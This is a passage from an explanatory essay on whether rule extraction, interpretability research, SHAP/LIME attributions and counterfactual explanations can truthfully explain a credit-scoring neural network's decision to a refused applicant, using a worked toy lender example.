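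Two assumptions limit the method further. It treats every unit as either fully on or fully off, whereas the lender's hidden units pass on quantities such as 2 and 1. It also works only on what Towell and Shavlik call knowledge-based networks, in which developers write down rules from a textbook, convert them into a network, and then refine them through training. The hidden units therefore start with names that mostly still apply after training, unlike those in a credit model trained from scratch, which have no names. Even in a knowledge-based network, several of the nine promoter rules remained weighted sums with a threshold, and Towell and Shavlik describe the set as "somewhat murky".

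### TREPAN: a tree from questions and answers

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from a neural network without examining the network's internal workings. It needs only a network that will return an output for any record. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a class. Researchers call a model that stands in for another in this way a surrogate.

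TREPAN first runs the training records through the network and relabels them with its outputs, so that the tree learns to predict those outputs rather than the real outcomes. It then picks the branch where another question could improve fidelity most. To find it, TREPAN multiplies the share of records that reach each branch by the share of those records for which the tree's prediction still differs from the network's. It tries many questions at the chosen branch and keeps the one that best separates the network's classes, after checking whether an M-of-N combination would do better.

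An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data further down the tree because each question divides the remaining records. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial records that fit the branch and having the network classify them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing each question. A branch ends when it is highly likely that nearly all its cases belong to one class, and the tree stops growing at 15 questions.

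The procedure is simple enough to run by hand on the small lender, using the 32 whole-number cases instead of generated ones, only single-feature questions, and a limit of three questions. The network approves 17 of the cases and refuses 15. TREPAN scores questions by the gain ratio, which is higher for questions that produce groups with a uniform result. "Is I at least 4?" scores 0.35, "Is I at least 3?" scores 0.24, and every other question scores lower. The tree therefore begins with I ≥ 4, and the network approves all eight cases that pass. For the remaining 24, the best question is whether M = 0. The network refuses eleven of the twelve cases with a missed payment and approves eight of the twelve without. The second group is more mixed, so the last question, whether I is at least 2, is used to split it.

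The finished tree is equivalent to the rule "approve if I ≥ 4, or if M = 0 and I ≥ 2". It agrees with the network in 29 of the 32 cases, a fidelity of 91%, and correctly refuses the first applicant. The best surrogate with one question, "approve if I ≥ 3", agrees in 25 cases (78%) and would approve her.

One of the three errors in the 91% rule matters a great deal to the applicant, even though the rule seems good enough to send out. The rule refuses anyone who earns €3,000 and has one missed payment, however long they have lived at their address, but the network approves them after four years there. If she relied on the rule, she would conclude that waiting was pointless, when the network would approve her after one more year. A surrogate can therefore predict a person's result correctly and still give the wrong reasons for it. This example does not show whether fidelity is also lower for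 some groups of people than for others.

Eight questions are enough to extend this tree until it matches all 32 cases, but it still refuses her at an income of €3,500, where the network outputs exactly 6 and approves her. The network trades income against time at the address, so its boundary slopes. A tree that asks about one feature at a time can only approximate that slope with steps.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four real tasks, and measured fidelity on cases that they had kept out of training:

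| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in the tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Party of a member of Congress, from votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

These trees are small. A standard program that learned directly from the protein data needed 155 questions and was slightly less accurate. The table can also be used to calculate how often the trees repeated the network's mistakes. There are only two classes, so exactly one of the two is right whenever the tree and the network disagree, and the three percentages in each row therefore determine how often both are wrong. The tree repeated about 83% of the network's mistakes for the members of Congress, but only about 40% for promoters. The weakness that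 Towell and Shavlik found in their own rules is therefore not limited to methods that take a network apart, although its size evidently depends on the task.

Lawyers have a separate reason to like pedagogical methods. Edwards and Veale suggest that a "model-of-a-model" might let a controller explain itself without revealing the protected details inside. A court-appointed expert could also build a surrogate with only permission to run records through the system. However, the surrogate describes only the system's behaviour, and the artificial records can distort it. TREPAN draws each feature separately from the range seen in training, so a credit version might rely partly on impossible records, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years at one address.

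If a surrogate matched the model on every possible record, the two would be the same function, and it would hardly matter to the person affected whether the surrogate described the "procedure actually applied" or only the model's behaviour. Real surrogates do not match the model on every record, and a description of behaviour cannot settle which of several procedures produced the cases it gets wrong. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) accepts that input-output explanations may be adequate for transparency, but argues for looking inside a network to learn what reasoning it uses. It looked for M-of-N rules in deep networks layer by layer, and for the inner layers it often found none that were both short and accurate.

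### Why the rules multiply

The lender's two hidden units gave four combinations of active and inactive. Each additional unit can double the number, so ten units allow 1,024 combinations and fifty allow more than a quadrillion. Many of these never occur. In a network with three features and fifty units in a single layer, at most 20,876 combinations can occur. But each has its own formula, and nobody would regard 20,876 formulas as intelligible information. Adding features and layers raises the limit steeply.

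Many regions could in principle share a rule, so one might hope for a clever program that always finds the shortest set. Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, showed that this is hard in the worst case. The reason takes only a few steps. Suppose that a network refuses everybody. Its shortest rule set is then simply "refuse". A program that always found the shortest rules quickly would therefore also reveal quickly whether any given network ever approves anybody. That question is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has one. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

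Even checking a rule that somebody else has supplied is difficult. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) considers networks built from max(0, ·) units, like the lender's, and rules of the form "whenever the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". It proves that deciding whether such a rule always holds is co-NP-complete. One record that breaks a rule is enough to disprove it, but there is no known fast way to establish in general that no such record exists, and finding one would prove that P equals NP.

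The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. Wurm's network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. A few units convert each input into two signals, one that reaches 1 when the variable is true and one that does so when it is false. For each clause, a unit adds up the three relevant signals and caps the total at 1. The output unit adds up the clause units and subtracts one less than the number of clauses (4 if there are five), so it can reach 1 only if every clause unit does. The rule "the output always stays below 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check such rules would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT. The same holds for M-of-N rules and for statements such as "more income never lowers the score".

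These results concern the worst case, and a lender doesn't train its network to encode logic puzzles. Checking rules on the small lender is easy. "Approve anybody who earns at least €4,000 and has missed at most one payment" holds for every applicant it covers, because the first unit then gives at least 3 and the network doubles it to at least 6. "Refuse anybody with a missed payment who earns €3,000 or less" is false, and the applicant's own record a year from now is a counterexample. Programs can check rules on networks of moderate size by working through the combinations of active units. But the results do rule out a general method that a regulator could require and expect to finish quickly on every network.

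Some questions about a model can remain hard to answer even after it is written as rules. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard and colleagues, 2021) examined nine queries, some asking for an explanation and others verifying a property. All nine have fast methods for decision trees, but none has one for neural networks, decision lists (rules applied in a fixed order) or sets of if-then rules joined by "or". A reader may understand each of SUBSET's 322 rules and still be unable to work out what the whole set implies. The fast methods for trees are a point in favour of TREPAN's use of one.

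### Rule extraction after 2020

Research on rule extraction has continued with much larger networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) tentatively claims the first method for extracting general logic rules from Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The method finds patterns of active hidden units, treats each pattern as a logical building block, and combines the blocks into rules that still only approximate the network's behaviour. This resembles the decompositional approach, but the method learns the rules from data instead of deriving them from the weights. A pattern of active units must also be translated before a layperson can understand it, whereas Towell and Shavlik had ready-made names that provided this translation.

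AIhub's *TELL: explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) describes a network designed to convert directly into logic, which avoids the need to extract rules. It belongs with models built to be readable from the start.

### Reading the computation inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the more ambitious successor to the decompositional methods. Its researchers try to identify what the parts of a trained network compute and how those parts combine to produce an output, mostly in language and image models. An old obstacle is that a single unit, or neuron, often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, and began training a second network to separate those concepts before analyzing the first.

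Goodfire, an interpretability company, disputes this. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons are already legible. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative directions, counted separately) have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable on its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

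Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran firmer tests on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a stricter test, they removed the neuron and substituted activity simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

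This is real progress in understanding what the parts do, but it does not yet explain how they combine to produce a decision. Even in the small lender's network, an applicant would learn from the labels "spare income" and "settled life" only roughly when each hidden unit is active. She would also need the weights and the threshold to work out her score of 5. A language model has a great many neurons, and their interactions matter as much as what each one does individually.

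Two of the largest research teams have stopped treating a complete account as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it can measure whether its tools help (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, its team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at several levels of abstraction.

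Part of the reason is urgency. Lindsey points to models solving more problems without writing out their reasoning, and to incidents of bad behaviour that need investigating. The team has also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but manageable to translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such translations, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

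*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translators. One copy of the language model learns to turn a list of internal numbers into a passage of text, and another learns to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. This resembles a fidelity test, because the text has to carry information about the numbers, but the reward does not explicitly require the text to be true when read in the ordinary way. The researchers found that the texts became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings by other methods, which a refused applicant would have no way to do.

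None of this work is aimed at credit scoring, where networks typically take a table of features as input and are far smaller than language models. The change of priorities still helps show what a controller can offer. Anthropic has specialist staff and access to its own models' weights, unrestricted by trade secrecy, but it still cannot give a full account of those models. A lender with a large network will not produce a full account for a customer through ordinary diligence.

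European law does not require a complete mechanistic account of the model, and such an account would probably fail the Court of Justice's test of intelligibility. The lender needs a true statement of limited scope, and rules that cover only part of the model can supply one. An example is "We refuse anybody who has missed at least one payment, earns €3,000 a month or less and has lived at their address for three years or less." This rule covers the first applicant and is exact, because nobody within those limits can score more than 5. It contains no formula, and it correctly leaves open the possibility that a fourth year at the address would make a difference. For a large network, finding such a rule and proving that it has no exceptions may be too hard. The lender can then offer a rule that held in every case it tested, as long as it describes the rule that way.

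## Can an explanation say how much each fact counted?

An explanation can show how much each fact counted, but only by comparing the person with someone else or with an average, and a different comparison can make a different fact the main reason. Courts already ask for this kind of information. For example, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden told SCHUFA to rank the factors behind a score by their influence. Computer scientists call the number given to each feature an attribution. Attribution methods explain one output at a time, so they work on models far too large to write out as rules. The two best known are LIME and SHAP.

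### LIME: a straight line near one person

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Like TREPAN, it only queries the model, but it imitates the model around a single record:

1. Make many altered copies of the record. For a text, LIME deletes words at random. For a table of numbers, it can shift the values.
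2. Run each copy through the model and note the score.
3. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. Close copies count almost fully and distant ones hardly at all.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted copies, usually with a cap on the number of features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

A convenient set of neighbours for the first applicant (I = 3, M = 1, Y = 3) is the 27 records, including her own, with incomes of €2,000 to €4,000, zero to two missed payments, and two to four years at the address. If €1,000, one missed payment and one year each count as a distance of 1, and σ is 1, the best-fitting formula gives 2 points per €1,000, −3.5 per missed payment and 0.79 per year. If all 27 records are weighted equally, the figure for a year drops to 0.67.

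Another year at her address would add exactly 1 point to the applicant's score. LIME's figure is lower because some of the neighbours have two missed payments, which switch off the second hidden unit, so time at the address adds nothing to their scores. Removing the applicant's missed payment would raise her score by 4 points and adding a second would lower it by 3, so LIME's coefficient of −3.5 describes neither change exactly.

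Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear formula where a model is far from linear even close to the record, and they suggested telling the user how well the formula fits. A rough list can still help a developer find flaws in a model. In one of their examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94% of test cases, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A refused applicant needs a more accurate list because she can't run more tests to follow up a clue like that, as a developer can.

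### Shapley values: dividing up a difference

A LIME coefficient is a rate, in points per unit, but an applicant may prefer to know how much of her shortfall each fact accounts for. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this form, which was how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on his solution in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), treating features as the players.

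The calculation needs a reference case to compare the applicant with. Start from the reference record, replace its values with the applicant's one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. As a formula, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

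Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features other than i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when i comes first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two possible sets S when i comes second.

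The reference here is a customer who earns €4,000, has no missed payments and has lived at her address for four years. Her score is 2·4 + 4 = 12.

- Replace the income: 2·3 + 4 = 10, a change of −2.
- Then the missed payment: 2·2 + 2 = 6, a change of −4.
- Then the time at the address: 2·2 + 1 = 5, a change of −1.

The other five orders give the same changes, because both hidden units stay active throughout. The attributions are therefore −2, −4 and −1, which sum to −7, the whole difference between 5 and 12.

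The order does matter if the reference customer has lived at her address for only one year, which gives her a score of 9. The missed payment lowers the score by 3 points if it goes in before the applicant's three years at her address, and by 4 points if it goes in afterwards. Each happens in half of the orders, so the missed payment's attribution is the average, −3.5. Income gets −2 and the address +1.5. The three attributions add up to −4, the difference between the applicant's score of 5 and the reference customer's 9.

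Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the reference score add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that the explanation treats as absent gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proves that, once somebody has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, only the Shapley formula has three properties: the contributions add up to the model's output (local accuracy), an absent feature gets no credit (missingness), and a feature's credit doesn't fall when the model changes to rely on it more (consistency). LIME with its usual weights violates local accuracy, consistency or both, although with a special set of weights it computes Shapley values.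 An exact Shapley calculation uses every combination of features. There are eight combinations for three features but more than a million for twenty, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

The proof doesn't specify what it means for a fact to be "absent." A credit model can't run with income left blank, so the explainer has to fill in some value.

### Compared with whom?

We can also compare the applicant with a customer who earns €2,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for six years. This customer scores 2·1 + 4 = 6 and just passes. Putting in the applicant's income raises the score to 8, a change of +2. Both have missed one payment, so that feature gets 0. Putting in the applicant's three years at her address lowers the score from 8 to 5, a change of −3. The changes add up to −1, again the difference between the two scores.

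A third option is to average over a background sample of customers, as SHAP programs commonly do. The last row of this table uses the 32 whole-number cases from the previous section as the sample.

| Reference | Its score | Income | Missed payment | Address | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000, no missed payment, 4 years | 12 | −2 | −4 | −1 | −7 |
| €2,000, one missed payment, 6 years | 6 | +2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
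| Average of the 32 cases | 5.63 | +1.00 | −1.94 | +0.31 | −0.63 |

The person and the model are the same in every row, and the arithmetic is correct throughout. Yet the main reason changes from the missed payment to the address and back again, and in the last row her three years at the address count in her favour.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit files. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the credit available on her credit cards and other revolving accounts. Delinquency was the largest factor when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but her credit use became the largest when she was compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers and who used 27% of their revolving credit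 on average.

Another choice is which customers to average over. Swapping values one at a time produces hybrid customers, with one person's income and another's payment history, and some may resemble nobody who exists. The alternative is to average only over customers who share the values already filled in. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in this second way, then simplified the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), the two versions are only sure to agree if the features are independent, which they rarely are in credit data. But in the second version, if a person's profession is correlated with her income, it can receive a large attribution even though the model never uses it.

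Smaller choices matter too. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that attributions can change when age enters the explanation as a band instead of an exact number. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces differences between explanations of the same case partly to random sampling in the software. A lender can make the result repeatable by storing its sample and settings, but this doesn't show that the sample was sensible.

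### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom said they often saw explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, as when a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They did not expect the numbers to match.

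The researchers turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which use the slope of the score with respect to each feature. Their data included 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features and 4,937 American defendants with seven. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations in multiple cases, meaning that one method's ranking tended to reverse the other's. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, perhaps because the methods have more ways to disagree about 20 features than about seven. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for a simple statistical model.

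A second group of practitioners judged pairs of conflicting explanations and described how they handled such conflicts in their own work. The paper's summary says that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve a disagreement. That figure is based on 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, such as a favourite method, five had no answer, and two tried to measure fidelity.

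Newer studies of credit data support the same conclusion. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that only six of the top ten features were the same under LIME and SHAP on the German loan data. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), another credit study, eight of the top ten were the same, but their order matched poorly (a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. The same study compared the SHAP rankings of five different models and found an average correlation of 0.78, so changing the explanation method changed the ranking more than changing the model did.

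*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports that, across different models using Taiwanese credit card data, the strongest and weakest features kept fairly stable SHAP ranks, while the ranks of the others varied considerably. A lender can therefore name the top feature more reliably than the fourth or fifth.

Some of this conflict arises because the methods measure different things. The slopes at the first applicant's record are 2, −4 and 1, so a plain gradient method ranks the missed payment first. Another method in the Krishna study multiplies each slope by the applicant's own value, which gives 6, −4 and 3 and puts income first. The gradient method measures the effect of small changes, while the other in effect compares her with somebody who has no income, no missed payments and no time at any address. These two methods consistently disagreed in the study, as one would expect.

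Tests of explanations can disagree about which one is best. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined three tests: whether the attributions predict how the score responds to altered inputs, whether the selected facts are enough to keep the model's output, and whether deleting those facts changes it. They proved that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Other tests can conflict too. For the small lender, the slopes 2, −4 and 1 predict small changes perfectly, whereas the attributions −2, −4 and −1 would predict that a rise in income lowers the score. But if the test is whether the numbers add up to the 7-point gap, only the attributions pass.

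### Three limits and their assumptions

Better software would not remove all these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference. It is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of separate contributions. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a path from the reference to the record.

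Such an attribution may not show how a small change in a feature would affect the score. If a model adds 2 points per €1,000 of income, an income of €3,000 gets −2 compared with a reference of €4,000, and a small rise would help. A second model could give the same points at €3,000 and €4,000, but have them fall between €3,000 and €3,500 and then climb steeply. The attribution would still be −2, but a small rise would hurt. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution and any local behaviour, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a random guess at whether to raise or lower a feature.

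The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously near the person, that the reference lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood, and that the model class includes functions with the necessary bends. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, but a linear scorecard does not, and its attributions are reliable. A lender could object that a trained credit model is unlikely to have a strange dip at €3,500. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this objection by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to guess whether increasing a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but not dependably.

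Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of the person's facts that settles the result by itself. One customer among the 32 cases has an income of €4,000, one missed payment and four years at her address. The lender approves everyone with that income, so income alone settles her result, and no minimal set includes the other two facts. Yet both still get nonzero Shapley values. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the values against the 32-case average are +0.48 for income, −0.11 for the missed payment and +0.10 for the address.

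This example is milder than theirs, since income still comes first. Their follow-up, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), reports that misleading rankings are fairly common among classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) concedes that the first demonstration relied on listing every possible function of a few features, which leaves open how often a large credit model behaves this way. The objection also depends on accepting that definition of relevance. A missed payment does reduce most customers' chances, and the −0.11 reflects that, but the figure doesn't show whether the missed payment made any difference to this customer's approval.

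Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the output. They start with all the models she considers possible, keep those that give her the output she received, and then keep only those that also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step rules out some pattern of results for other people. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP explanations rule out no such pattern, because a very deep tree can put each of the other people in a separate small region and set their results freely without changing its outputs for the records that determine her SHAP values.

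If the tree's depth is limited, SHAP becomes informative, although the definition requires only that the applicant learn something, possibly very little. Background knowledge therefore matters a great deal. Suppose she knows that her lender's formula is linear and receives the attributions in the first row of the table. Dividing each by the difference from the reference gives her 2 per €1,000, −4 per missed payment and 1 per year, which is a complete account of how the lender treats everybody. But the small lender's model is not linear, so the formula she would work out, 2I − 4M + Y, refuses some people whom the network approves.

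A fourth result is about consistency between models. If two features carry nearly the same information, a trained model may put most of its weight on either one and predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning it ranks every pair of features. For a person refused by a particular model, faithfulness to that model matters most. But a lender that retrains its model every month might give two identical applicants different main reasons without any gain in accuracy.

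### The defence: state the question and the reference

Defenders of attribution accept much of this but reply that the problem is that people don't state the question an attribution is meant to answer. Sarpong and Commey write that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that the question of which of two methods is correct usually has no answer until someone says what they are meant to measure. They propose a ten-item checklist to get anyone who publishes attributions to state the choices behind them. On this view, the three rows of the earlier table do not conflict, because they measure different things.

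Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, had already developed such an approach at the American bank Wells Fargo. Their Baseline Shapley method compares a refused applicant with a fixed reference record, so it needs only the model's outputs for mixtures of the two. Sudjianto and Burakov compare refused applicants with people who only just passed, which fits the question "why did I fall short?" better than an ideal customer does. (American credit rules mention both this comparison and one with all applicants as ways to select reasons.)

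This reply works as far as definition goes. With a fixed reference and a fixed way of filling in absent features, the Shapley values are unique and another person can recalculate them. It does not settle which reference to use, and even "a customer who just passed" is too vague. Each of these customers scores exactly 6:

| Reference customer | Income | Missed payment | Address | Main reason for refusal |
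|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3,000, no missed payment, just moved in | 0 | −3 | +2 | Missed payment |
| €4,000, one missed payment, just moved in | −2 | 0 | +1 | Income |
| €3,000, one missed payment, 4 years | 0 | 0 | −1 | Address |

Every row adds up to −1, the applicant's true shortfall, but each gives a different reason. Averaging over many passing customers avoids picking one by hand, but the answer then depends on the mix of customers. Shanklin and colleagues similarly concluded that the purpose of the notice justifies some of the choices in a bank's procedure for selecting reasons and leaves others open.

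In European law, the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", but the small lender's network never compares the applicant with another customer. Only the explanation introduces that comparison. The threshold of 6 is part of the procedure, which is a good argument for choosing a reference close to it. But an order to rank factors by influence has no unique answer for a model like this one until somebody specifies the comparison. A controller should therefore name its reference next to the ranking, and should choose it before seeing the individual result so that it can't pick whichever comparison gives the least embarrassing reason.

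### What the applicant may conclude

Suppose the lender writes: "Compared with a customer who earns €4,000, has no missed payments and has lived at the same address for four years, you scored 7 points lower. Your missed payment accounts for 4 of these points, your income for 2 and your time at your address for 1." The applicant can conclude that the three figures account for the whole gap between her and that customer, and that the model uses all three features, because swapping the value of an ignored feature would never change the score. This could matter to somebody who suspects discrimination, because a non-zero figure for postcode, if calculated by swapping, proves that the model uses postcode.

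A fact can get 0 and still affect the score. In the comparison with the €2,000 customer, the missed payment gets 0 only because both people have one. Removing it would raise the applicant's score from 5 to 9. A fact with a small figure can also matter to her chances. Her address accounts for only 1 of the 7 points, yet one more year there would get her approved.

Percentages make the list look more reliable than it is. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives a typical example, in which an age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. By the same method, the applicant's missed payment is 57% of the reason in the letter above. In the comparison with the €2,000 customer, her address is 300% of the reason, because her higher income offsets two thirds of its effect.

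An attribution also doesn't describe cause and effect in the world. Suppose the applicant's working hours were cut, which lowered her income and led her to miss the payment. The lost hours caused two of the three items but don't appear on the list. And the −4 doesn't mean that missing a payment made her less able to repay, because training finds correlations, not causes.

Attributions and causal effects can differ widely. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) trained a model on American mortgage records, and SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points of the chance of refusal to race. A causal analysis of the same records put the direct effect of race at 1.9 points, with another 6.1 acting through factors such as credit scores and debt relative to income. SHAP assigns that indirect part to the financial features, where it looks like ordinary credit risk. The causal figures depend on assumptions about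 which factors influence which and can be disputed, but a small attribution to race is not evidence that race made little difference.

Górski concludes that consumers need a justification with facts, rules and an argument they can answer, not numerical weights. That may be too sweeping, since the lender's letter at least gives the applicant a reason to check whether the missed payment is really hers. But it doesn't show her what to do now. For that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct method than any attribution, which is to change the record and run it through the model again to see what happens.

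## Is it enough to say what would have changed the result?

Saying what would have changed the result is often enough for a person who wants a better answer next time, provided that she can make the change and the lender keeps the same criteria. It does not adequately explain how the model works. Computer scientists call such a statement a counterfactual explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who is refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and told that £45,000 would have been enough. Wachter and Mittelstadt had just denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, but they and Russell proposed that controllers should give counterfactuals anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions.

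### Searching for the nearest approval

Training holds the customers' records fixed and adjusts the model's weights. The search for a counterfactual does the reverse: it holds the weights fixed and adjusts one person's record. Wachter and colleagues write the task as

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's record, x′ the altered record, f(x′) its score and y′ the score she needs. The first term is large when the altered record's score is far from the target, and the second, d, is large when that record differs a lot from her own. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, the program solves for x′, increases λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

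The first applicant scores 5 and needs 6. If only her income changes, and a is the monthly rise in thousands of euros, her score becomes 5 + 2a. With a as the distance, the expression to minimise is λ(2a − 1)² + a, which is smallest at a = 1/2 − 1/(8λ). When λ = 1, her income rises by €375 a month and her score is 5.75. When λ = 10, the rise is €487.50 and the score is 5.975. As λ grows, the rise approaches €500, the figure the lender would send her.

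Such algebra isn't possible for a large network, so the program follows the slope of the expression step by step, as in training. Because it can get stuck at a record that is better only than its close neighbours, Wachter and colleagues start from several random records and keep the best result. They suggest offering the others as alternatives. The formula's squared term also penalises overshooting, so removing the missed payment, which takes the applicant to 9, counts as a miss by 3 points. Since lenders don't mind a score that is too high, they can instead search for the closest record that the model approves.

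The applicant doesn't need to see any of this. The lender runs the search and sends her a sentence about her own data. Wachter and colleagues doubt that she could use the internal workings anyway, since large networks already had more than ten million parameters and human working memory holds about seven items. Unlike surrogates and LIME's straight lines, the sentence involves no approximation. If the model approves the altered record when the lender runs it, the statement is true of that model.

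### Nearest by whose measure?

Any one of three changes would have got the applicant approved: €500 more a month, one more year at her address, or no missed payment. Which change is smallest depends on how the lender compares euros with years and payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is a typical customer's distance from the median, and adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

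Suppose the lender's customers are the 32 whole-number cases used earlier. The typical deviations are €1,000, half a missed payment and one year, so the raise has a distance of 0.5, the extra year 1 and the missed payment 2. The lender cites the applicant's income because the raise has the smallest distance. Now suppose the customers have similar incomes, with a typical deviation of €400, but more varied times at their current address, with a typical deviation of four years. The raise then has a distance of 1.25 and the extra year only 0.25, so the lender cites her time at her address instead, even though neither her record nor the model has changed.

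Ties are possible too. If the deviations are €1,000 and two years, the raise and the extra year both have a distance of 0.5. So does every mixture that gains one point, such as €250 more and six months longer. And if most customers have never missed a payment, the deviation for missed payments is zero, and the formula can't divide by it. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases, and that choice can also change the answer.

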